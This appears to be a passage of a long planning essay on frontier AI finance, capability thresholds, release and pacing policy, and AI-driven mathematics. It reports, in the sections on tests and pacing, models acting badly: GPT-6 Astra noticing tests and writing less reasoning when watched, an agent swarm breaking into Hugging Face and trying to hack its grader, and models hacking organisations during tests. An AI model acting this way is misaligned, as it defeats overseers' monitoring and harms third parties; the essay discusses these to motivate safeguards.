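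Chipmakers take on risk too. In October a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone arranged $63 billion for a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that if Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers the gap between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price. If $40 billion is outstanding and the chips sell for $15 billion, Broadcom pays $14 billion. The lenders recover $29 billion and lose $11 billion, most of which falls on lenders repaid after the banks, such as Blackstone.

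The guarantee makes the loans safer, but Anthropic would most likely default because of a slump in demand for AI, which would also cut the price of used chips. Broadcom would then owe the most just as its own sales were falling. Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) reports that Broadcom had already guaranteed up to $29 billion in an earlier deal for Anthropic, and that the rating agency Moody's warned about several such deals in quick succession.

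Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion for lease payments through notes that can convert into shares. The interest rate is 9%, but if Anthropic misses its revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the notes may convert at 85% of the market price. At that discount, converting the full $42 billion would give Broadcom shares worth $49.4 billion, at the other shareholders' expense. This kind of finance keeps a developer going through a bad year, but its cost rises when revenue falls short.

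Selling shares avoids that problem because the company never has to repay the money. Anthropic's public offering in November raised $81.3 billion, and suppliers including Google, Nvidia and Broadcom put in another $26 billion privately, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. An extra $40 billion from share sales would raise the invented developer's safe order from $73 billion to $87 billion. But suppliers that buy shares are partly financing their own sales, and they would lose money as both investors and sellers if the developer failed.

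| Arrangement | Who bears the loss if revenue comes too late |
|---|---|
| Contract payable even if unused | The developer, then the cloud company if the developer goes bankrupt |
| Contract with 90 days' notice | Mostly the supplier |
| Chip lease with a guarantee | The developer, then the chipmaker and junior lenders |
| Notes that convert to shares | Existing shareholders, and the chipmaker if the developer fails |
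| New shares | Shareholders, including the public |

### Dividing compute between customers, research and safety

In Amodei's account, a developer chooses how much computing capacity to buy, and demand then largely determines how it is split between research and customers. If customers want less than expected, research gets more, and if they want more, research gets less. Anthropic's spending fits this only partly. Customers wanted more than it could supply in the first half of 2026, yet by Tom's Hardware's estimate at least 66% of its compute spending went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27% to serving paying customers. A year earlier, the customers' share had been up to 44%. Anthropic seems to have protected its research while it turned business away, although cheaper serving also lowered the customers' share.

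The breakdown has no separate line for safety work, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split. Safety research can easily lose computing capacity because using its chips to serve customers brings in money immediately. A developer can prevent this by reserving capacity for safety research in advance and allowing only the board to release it for other uses.

Reserving a fixed amount of compute for safety isn't enough if customer demand is lower than expected. Suppose the invented developer orders $73 billion of compute for customers and $30 billion for research, with $3 billion of the research compute reserved for safety. If revenue only triples, customers use $30 billion and the other $43 billion becomes available for research. Total research compute rises to $73 billion, and safety's share of it drops from 10% to 4%. Weak demand could then speed up AI research without increasing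 safety work. The developer should therefore reserve $3 billion or 10% of research compute for safety, whichever is larger.

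## Setting thresholds and deciding who gets access

A developer that has the compute to train a stronger model must then decide who may use it, starting with its own staff. Developers try to settle part of this beforehand with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have said they will take stated precautions. The whole decision runs roughly as follows:

1. Set the thresholds, and the precautions that go with them, before training the model.
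2. Test the model against the thresholds.
3. Use it inside the company.
4. Open it to selected users, such as security teams.
5. Release it to everyone.

The developer can hold the model back at any point after testing. It can also withdraw the model later, but that won't undo research the model has already sped up or an attack someone has already carried out with it. For a company planning for AGI, the most important thresholds are those for automated AI research, because they apply at the third step, when hardly anyone outside the company has seen the model.

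### Thresholds for automated AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in July, sets out two ways for AI to cross the threshold. The first is to become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which means that Anthropic observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the rate there would otherwise be, and twice the fastest rate ever sustained without much help from AI. Automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to speed up further.

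The doubling refers to progress, not to researchers' productivity. If a normal year brings three times as much training compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain.

In July Anthropic also ruled out cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose ideas are running out, and progress would fall to half its old rate without AI, but AI keeps it at the old rate. The threshold isn't met, even though progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI. That makes sense if the aim is to detect a runaway loop, but it also means a company could come to depend on AI for half its progress without meeting the threshold.

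OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set their thresholds elsewhere. The table uses their 2025 versions, and a planner should check for later revisions.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | AI could replace the research staff, or progress doubles | "High": AI helps each researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would. "Critical": AI is a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Lower level: AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past. Higher level: AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
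| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group. The board can overrule them | Internal governance bodies |
| What must follow | Stronger security and monitoring, and a published risk report | Tighter security at "High". At "Critical", no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security, and a reviewed safety argument before general release or large-scale internal use |

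A company whose rate of progress had exactly doubled could have met Anthropic's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's lower one, but it would still be far below OpenAI's "Critical" level. A generation of models that took 20 weeks in 2024 would take that company 10 weeks, and OpenAI's threshold is four weeks. News that a developer has "crossed the threshold" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which company's threshold is meant.

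### What Anthropic has to do

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to have precautions in place by then, including ambitious security research and logs of all critical AI development. AI will search the logs for signs of sabotage by staff or models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, normally hear about it afterwards. The decision needs their approval only if the company's case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models would create most of the risk anyway.

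Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations. In one, it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risks are contained, but Anthropic can't yet make an equally strong case. In the most likely situation, a close race in which some rivals are careless, Anthropic may still pause but hasn't promised to.

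Until February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped this commitment because if a careful company pauses alone, the least careful one may set the pace. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's framework has had a similar escape clause since 2025, which allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without such safeguards.

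GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better to be honest about such limits than to keep commitments the company wouldn't follow in practice. That's fair, but GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. If every developer's restraint depends on the others', one careless company can lead all of them to abandon it.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

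In August Anthropic reported that its models had not reached the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The same day METR published its finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read that report and Anthropic's policy, as saying it looked as though the "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed".

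Anthropic came close to agreeing within a week. It had warned in its stock-market prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic went further in an amendment filed on 10 November, determining that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that this model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the amendment is about where the company's research is going.

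The difference matters in practice because Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers "highly capable" models, meaning models that it concludes have crossed the threshold. If the company has crossed it but no existing model has, it isn't clear that this duty applies yet. Anthropic had also rewritten the threshold twice since the start of April, to bring it closer to what it had originally meant. The changes may well be improvements, but a threshold rewritten twice in the months before a company reaches it is hardly fixed in advance. In November, ETV Bharat printed a promise by co-founder Sam McCandlish to publish the company's analysis of where it stands.

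A developer can avoid some of this trouble by setting an earlier warning level, so that the precautions are ready when AI reaches the real threshold:

warning level = 1 + (threshold − 1) / 2^(time needed for precautions / doubling time)

Here the levels are rates of progress relative to the old pace, and the doubling time applies to the amount above 1. Suppose that amount doubles every eight months and better security takes 12 months to build. For a threshold of 2, the warning level is 1 + 1/2^1.5, or about 1.35. METR's range for Anthropic runs from 1.3 to 3, so nobody can reliably tell 1.35 from 2 with present methods. The developer should therefore start the security work at the first credible sign of acceleration. If it waits for clear evidence that the pace has doubled, the security will be ready at least a year late.

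### Tests that a model can recognize

Thresholds also depend on tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Rodriguez reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, which makes its good behavior in tests less reassuring. When testers told Astra that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of that reasoning. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI had at least paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and do more tests, after finding how good Astra was at hacking.

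On 28 September, three weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI halted the rollout of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company wanted to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behavior. A capability threshold could easily have missed this problem because it covers what a model can do, while the researchers were worried about what the model did without permission. A release rule needs a separate condition for behavior, such as no unexplained attempt to get around a restriction during the last month of testing.

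A model can also do harm during testing. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its test runs and announced in July that Claude had hacked three organizations. In September, after questions from The Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a security test in May. These attacks did not depend on a public release, so the developer should restrict the model's internet access and arrange for someone to monitor it before the first test begins.

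### Internal use or release

Keeping a model inside the company denies it to criminals and gives the developer's researchers a tool that competitors don't have. But outsiders then know little about what AI can do. Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, points out that Anthropic's acceleration is hard to see from its public products alone.

Anthropic's reporting rules only partly close this gap. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, describing its models as of a date up to 30 days earlier. If staff start using a model just after that date, it could go almost seven months without appearing in a report. If Anthropic determines that the model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed, however, it has 30 days to publish. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered an unreleased model and described a review before internal use. Other developers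 could copy both practices.

Releasing a model brings in revenue and lets customers, scientists and independent testers use it, but also gives criminals a chance to misuse it. Limited access is a compromise that both leading companies have used. Anthropic has limited access to Claude Mythos, and OpenAI did the same with Astra's most advanced hacking capabilities.

How long the limited stage should last depends on what the selected users can do in that time. Suppose a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software, and security teams with early access can fix 10 a day. Fixing them all would take 100 days. If the developer releases the model to everyone after 30 days, attackers can use it to look for the 700 that remain. But if a rival will release an equally capable model on day 60, attackers can use that one to look for the remaining 400, even if the developer still restricts its own.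 The developer should then focus on giving more teams early access, because extending the wait beyond day 60 would achieve much less.

### When the government intervenes

A developer in the United States can't make this decision alone. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues it has become a licensing system in practice.

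Events that summer support this. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government may have had good reasons in both cases, but a company can't plan around a voluntary system if officials can also pull a product from the market.

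A developer can at best treat government approval as a stage of uncertain length. It can give the government access while its own final tests are still running, so that the 30 days overlap with them. It should also keep the previous model available. If a new model brings in $40 million a day, the company loses $760 million when it withdraws the model for 19 days, or $190 million if it can move three-quarters of that business to the older model.

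### The case for pacing

Thresholds only help if the precautions are ready in time. One way to make time for them is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the improvement of the most capable models so that safety work can catch up. According to Fist and Khan in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, more than 1,300 employees of US frontier developers have signed an open letter asking the government to help develop the tools for pacing.

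Dario Amodei took up the idea in September and gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps build its successors. The second is the July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, attacked targets unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the program grading them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

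Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models then were too weak to deceive people or carry out serious attacks, so researchers couldn't study those problems in them. Today's models can do both, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

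- Independent evaluators work inside each frontier developer, with roughly the access of an employee, and check that it keeps its promises.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace. Governments would have to help, since competitors face legal obstacles to some of these agreements.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China, with some way of verifying it.

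Anthropic immediately committed to giving the evaluators access, and OpenAI followed. But thezvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators have had less access than an employee, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turned the plan into proposals for US law. Amodei wants mandatory risk assessments, testing by government or licensed auditors, and evaluators inside every frontier developer. He also wants the government to be able to block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. His proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly better model can be used to help improve future ones would become a legal requirement, and an agency could extend it.

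Anthropic has taken some smaller steps on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* lists them:

- It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if its safety work isn't far enough along.
- It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later models.
- It postponed the full internal use of one frontier model.
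- It paused the general release of new frontier models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that the pause lasts until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse, and that safety research is exempt from the 14-day wait.

### How much time these measures gain

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, and the run that starts in January can use whatever staff learn in the meantime.

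The waiting period is more promising because it limits the feedback loop itself and applies again to every new model. A simple calculation shows how it works. Suppose a new model makes research 1.2 times as fast as the old one did. If staff have to keep using the old model for 14 days, they fall behind by:

14 × (1 − 1/1.2) ≈ 2.3 days

Over six generations of models, that adds up to two weeks. If each new model instead doubled the speed of research, each wait would delay progress by seven days, for a total of six weeks. The rule therefore slows a fast loop much more than a slow one, which is why Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

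Lifland's much more detailed model gives similar-sized results. A Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive about two weeks later if Anthropic kept the 14-day wait, and about two months later with a 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027. The delays to Top-Expert-Dominating AI are roughly twice as long.

A pause can be useful for the work staff do during it, as well as for how long it delays capabilities. Amodei says the six-week training delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Outsiders can learn little from that count about how serious the issues were. But if a few of them would have let somebody steal a model, the delay was worthwhile even though it barely changed the date of AGI.

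### Objections to pacing

Some critics think Amodei is asking for far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei proposes slowing from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop the car. Even if all research stopped during each 14-day wait, the waits for six generations would add up to only 84 days. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He doesn't believe anyone is a year or two away from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, so he thinks the slowdown has to last many years. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. thezvi points out that Amodei doesn't explain what would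 convince him of that.

The opposite worry is that competitors will catch up during a delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that a six-week delay is substantial, because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A single company can therefore delay for weeks, but probably not for a year. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all expressed support in September, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk endorsed the full plan. Google then released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

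Governments were even less welcoming. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang also disagreed with the idea. China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The accusation has some basis, because Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. His answer to Trump is that export controls and better protection against theft would preserve the American lead while developers slowed down. This is coherent as American policy, but it makes the third step of his plan harder, because he is asking China to cooperate with countries that are trying to keep it behind.

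Other critics distrust whoever would enforce the rules. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei gives the regulator enormous power without explaining who would control it. He also expects the largest developers to write the rules in their own favor, because only they can afford the lawyers. Amodei wants a clearly defined administrative process for blocking models, which would help a little. Lifland accepts that officials will make contested judgments about poorly understood risks, but prefers this to leaving the decision to companies with a financial interest in it.

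In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, so nobody can say how fast it is moving. A waiting period needs less measurement than a limit on the overall pace, but the law would still have to specify which models count as significantly better. To prevent developers from avoiding the wait by making many small improvements, a rule could compare each version with the last one that went through a full waiting period. If the threshold were three points on a capabilities index, the third one-point improvement would then trigger the wait.

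The same discussion included investor David Sacks's argument that product liability is enough. Courts can make a company pay for damage, which gives it a reason to be careful. But this threat works poorly when the damage could exceed what the company owns. Even Anthropic's $132 billion in cash and similar assets might not cover the losses that Amodei fears. He wants to keep liability and add regulation.

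The hardest objection to answer is that delay also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a long pause in AI progress could postpone other cures. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress think tank, take this harm seriously and don't call for an immediate slowdown. They want the government to prepare the means for one now, choosing measures that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. A 14-day wait is short enough to meet that standard. If Anthropic tries the wait on its next few models, it can find out whether staff follow the rule, how much research the rule delays, and whether two weeks is long enough to find problems with a model.

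## Planning for faster science

The harm to patients from a slowdown depends on how much AI speeds up science, which so far varies enormously by field. In the autumn of 2026, AI settled mathematical questions that had been open for up to 167 years. Medicine has had no comparable advance, mainly because new treatments take years to test.

### What AI has done

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly prime numbers are spread along the number line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in an easier setting. Stepanov's proof relies on a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims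 he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge replaced that technique with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

The proof was written as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Lean's community certified it a day later, after running several independent checkers. Others soon shortened the proof to 76,000 lines.

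The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, according to the equations engineers use to describe it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents found that it can, under a smooth outside force. Staff assigned some groups of agents to prove that the flow stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, staff moved agents from other problems and gave them that solution to build on. Staff also passed the most useful ideas between groups. The agents finished 88 hours after the first of them started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

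The work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, so the Navier–Stokes share would cost about $6.5 million.

A month later, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts in 372 groups, after giving its model about 4,000 problems. *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, in The Indian Express, reports that nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt. The average result needed about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each group answers one problem, the model produced a result worth publishing on about 9% of the problems.

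One of the manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, such as dividing a network in two while cutting as many links as possible, doing even slightly better than the best standard approximation is as hard as the hardest problems in a very large class. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

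AI has also done well in some fields that depend on data. AFP reported in November that the three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's hurricane model are, on average, as good as the two-day forecasts from earlier models. In a Microsoft study published in October, an AI system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, while physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%.

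### Why these fields came first

In all these cases, people could check the AI's answers quickly and cheaply. A computer can check a proof in hours. Weather forecasters have decades of measurements to train on, and they find out within days whether a forecast was right. Microsoft's cases had known diagnoses. But a chemist who gets a drug design from an AI has to make the molecule, test it on cells and animals, and then wait years to see what it does to people.

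Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* therefore predicts that AI will transform fields based on deduction before those based on experiment. It mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens in a failed attempt to build a realistic quantum theory of gravity. The failure is weak evidence about what AI can do in physics, since the Navier–Stokes agents used over 300 times as many tokens. But even a complete theory of gravity would need an experiment to show that it describes our universe.

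The mathematical results are also a long way from practical use. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that real fluids consist of molecules, so the infinite speeds have no immediate practical consequences. Another of OpenAI's results concerns matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the world's computing. The work grows as a power of the matrix size, and the result lowers the exponent from about 2.37 to 2.25. For matrices with a million rows, the lower exponent alone would cut the work by a factor of five, but thezvi notes that nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

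### The limit set by slow steps

A simple formula shows how much the slow steps matter. If AI makes a share p of a project's work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A drug programme might last ten years, seven of them in clinical trials. If AI makes the other three years of work ten times faster, that work takes 0.3 years. The whole programme still takes 7.3 years, an overall speed-up of 1.37 times.

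| What gets faster | Other work (years) | Trials (years) | Total (years) | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 7 | 10 | 1 |
| Other work, 10 times | 0.3 | 7 | 7.3 | 1.37 |
| Other work becomes instant | 0 | 7 | 7 | 1.43 |
| Trials, twice | 3 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 1.54 |
| Other work 10 times, trials twice | 0.3 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 2.63 |
| Everything, 10 times | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 10 |

Halving the length of the trials saves more time than making all the other work instant. Once AI has sped up the laboratory work tenfold, a better AI can save at most another four months unless it also shortens the trials.

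The formula gives the time for one project but doesn't account for how many projects can run at once. If AI finds ten times as many good drugs and hospitals can test them all in parallel, ten times as many will reach patients, though none in less than 7.3 years. Parallel testing helps less when researchers need the results of one trial to design the next drug, because they can complete only one full round in a decade.

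### What would shorten the trials

Drugs that work better would shorten trials most directly. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter of the patients. A trial that has to recruit 2,400 people at 100 a month and then follow the last of them for a year would take 36 months. If the drug had twice the effect, the trial would need 600 people and take 18 months, 12 of them for follow-up.

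Researchers can shorten the follow-up by measuring an early sign of the outcome, such as a substance in the blood. If a test at three months reliably predicted the one-year result, the same trial would take nine months. But a drug may improve the sign without helping the patient. In a US trial around 1990, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increased deaths. AI might find better early signs, but proving that one is reliable also takes long trials.

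Fewer failures would also help. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If AI raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, companies would need five programmes for each approved drug instead of ten, though each would still take as long.

The first Covid vaccines went from design to authorization in under a year, mostly because companies overlapped the stages of testing, governments paid for factories before the results were in, and the virus was so common that trials quickly saw enough infections to compare the groups. These reasons had little to do with intelligence. A company testing a drug for a rare, slow disease can also overlap the stages if it has the money and the regulator agrees, but it can't make the disease progress faster. It also takes five years to observe how a drug affects people after five years.

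### Decades of biology in a few years

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. The last row of the table shows the same tenfold speed-up, which shortens seven years of trials to about eight months.

Amodei knew about the trials, but he argued that a few discoveries, such as gene editing, drive most progress in biology, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He also thought trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work. The first argument is fairly convincing for laboratory methods, which scientists can adopt without a trial. For treatments, the prediction will come true only if nearly every drug becomes as easy to test as a Covid vaccine. The prediction hasn't failed, since his 5 to 10 years start when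 powerful AI arrives. But in early 2026, when he explained to Dwarkesh Patel why Anthropic wasn't buying more chips, he stressed how long it takes to manufacture a cure and get it approved once it exists.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made a different objection for Epoch AI in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They argued that research explains less of past economic growth than people assume, and that automating all of it requires many skills besides reasoning, including hands-on laboratory work. An AI with all those skills could already do most other jobs, and doing them would be worth more than doing research. The events of 2026 only partly fit this argument. AI surpassed specialists in parts of mathematics long before it could do most office work, so in some fields research can be automated before most other work. But those results have so far brought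 publicity and almost no money. Erdil and Barnett were also writing about economic value, and a cure for a rare disease can matter a great deal without noticeably raising GDP.

### How OpenAI's goals have fared

In November 2025 OpenAI said it expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. That forecast was far too cautious for mathematics, because an OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize, in September 2026. There is much less evidence about the experimental sciences.

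The goals didn't name a field or define "significant", so the company can claim success in whichever field it comes first. A planner needs a narrower goal, such as having two independent laboratories confirm at least five new drug targets proposed by the AI by the end of 2028. An outsider could check whether the company met that goal, and the company might well miss it.

### Which fields get compute

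Mathematics is an easy way to show what a model can do, but a developer that aims to help people should direct its compute mainly to fields where someone has the capacity to test the model's results.

Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 links between genes and diseases, and ten of them are real. A laboratory experiment detects 80% of real links but also wrongly confirms 5% of false ones. The laboratory will confirm eight real links and about 50 false ones, so a confirmed link has a 14% chance of being real. Repeating the experiment on those 58 leaves about six real links and two or three false ones. The compute to propose the links might cost a few thousand dollars. At $5,000 per experiment, the first round of testing costs $5 million and the second costs $290,000.

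A developer with $10 million for this field should therefore spend nearly all of it on laboratories. More proposals would only lengthen the queue, but an AI that ranked the 1,000 proposals well enough to put most of the real links in the top 200 would cut the cost of the first round by 80%. One workable rule is to give a field more compute only when a partner has booked the experiments. Mathematics can have a small fixed share, with some money set aside to pay people to explain the results.

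### Which scientists get access

The strongest models are often unreleased, so the developer decides which scientists can use them. Nine leading researchers set up the independent, unpaid Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) after OpenAI approached some of them for advice. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks developers to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. OpenAI followed some of the group's other advice but plans to continue this testing. The Indian Express' *Mathematicians did not ask for this* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, responded by urging mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

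Selective access also causes problems. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, reports second-hand in *Getting Access* that a small group of US theorists is arranging preferred access to models and compute from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He also says some panels at a recent physics workshop were for academics only, because participants feared that people connected to the developers would take their ideas and use better models to exploit them.

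AGMAI proposes that existing nonprofits distribute the developers' money for explaining AI proofs, and the same nonprofits could distribute access to the models. Scientists would apply openly, and the developer would check only for security risks. Limited compute is a weak reason to refuse access, at least in mathematics, since most of the October results took one prompt and about three hours of compute each. Safety is a better reason, because a model that can prove theorems may also be able to hack, but the developer could run approved problems itself and send back the answers.

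### How results are checked

Lean checks whether a proof is valid, but someone still has to confirm that the theorem it proves is the one the developer announced. This was quick for the Riemann hypothesis because Lean's mathematics library already contained a standard statement of it for comparison.

Checking a proof about the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics was harder. OpenAI gave five physicists, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, a proof that the theory exists in a mathematically rigorous form. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the object constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The physicists wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that the proof lacked proper credit for the earlier work it builds on.

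The physicists kept the material private while they checked it, although OpenAI had already announced the results. Woit complains in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that nobody else could challenge the announcement for a month. OpenAI had described one part as a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particles, but Woit found that it left out the Higgs field, an essential component. The physicists released all the material on 25 November, marked as unassessed.

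OpenAI was trying three ways of releasing results at once. The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* reports that another group of experts was to explain a computer science result whose proof was public from the start, and UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that a mathematical result was released directly to the public. The physicists' private check was clearly useful, but they could have done it with the proof in public. A developer that wants a private check should hold back the announcement as well.

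Even a correct proof may leave people without an explanation. Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet understand all of his. AGMAI therefore asks developers to do several things when they release a proof that nobody understands:

- search the literature and cite the ideas the proof uses, even if the model found them independently
- publish the model's name, the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost
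- say how they chose the problems, and how many similar ones the model failed to solve
- pay for the work of understanding the result, without directing it.

In October OpenAI published the number of problems it had tried and estimates of the compute, but not the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The number of problems tried is worth publishing in every field, because a planner who sees only the successes can't tell whether spending another $1 million is likely to produce one.

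### Who gets the credit

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent most of a year working on fluid equations with Alpöge, who took part in a personal capacity. They used several AI models, including OpenAI's. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof for fluids without friction, under a smooth outside force. On 1 September OpenAI heard a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and it started its agents working the same day. Buckmaster published just before midnight on 7 September, sooner than he had planned, and OpenAI published about 12 hours later.

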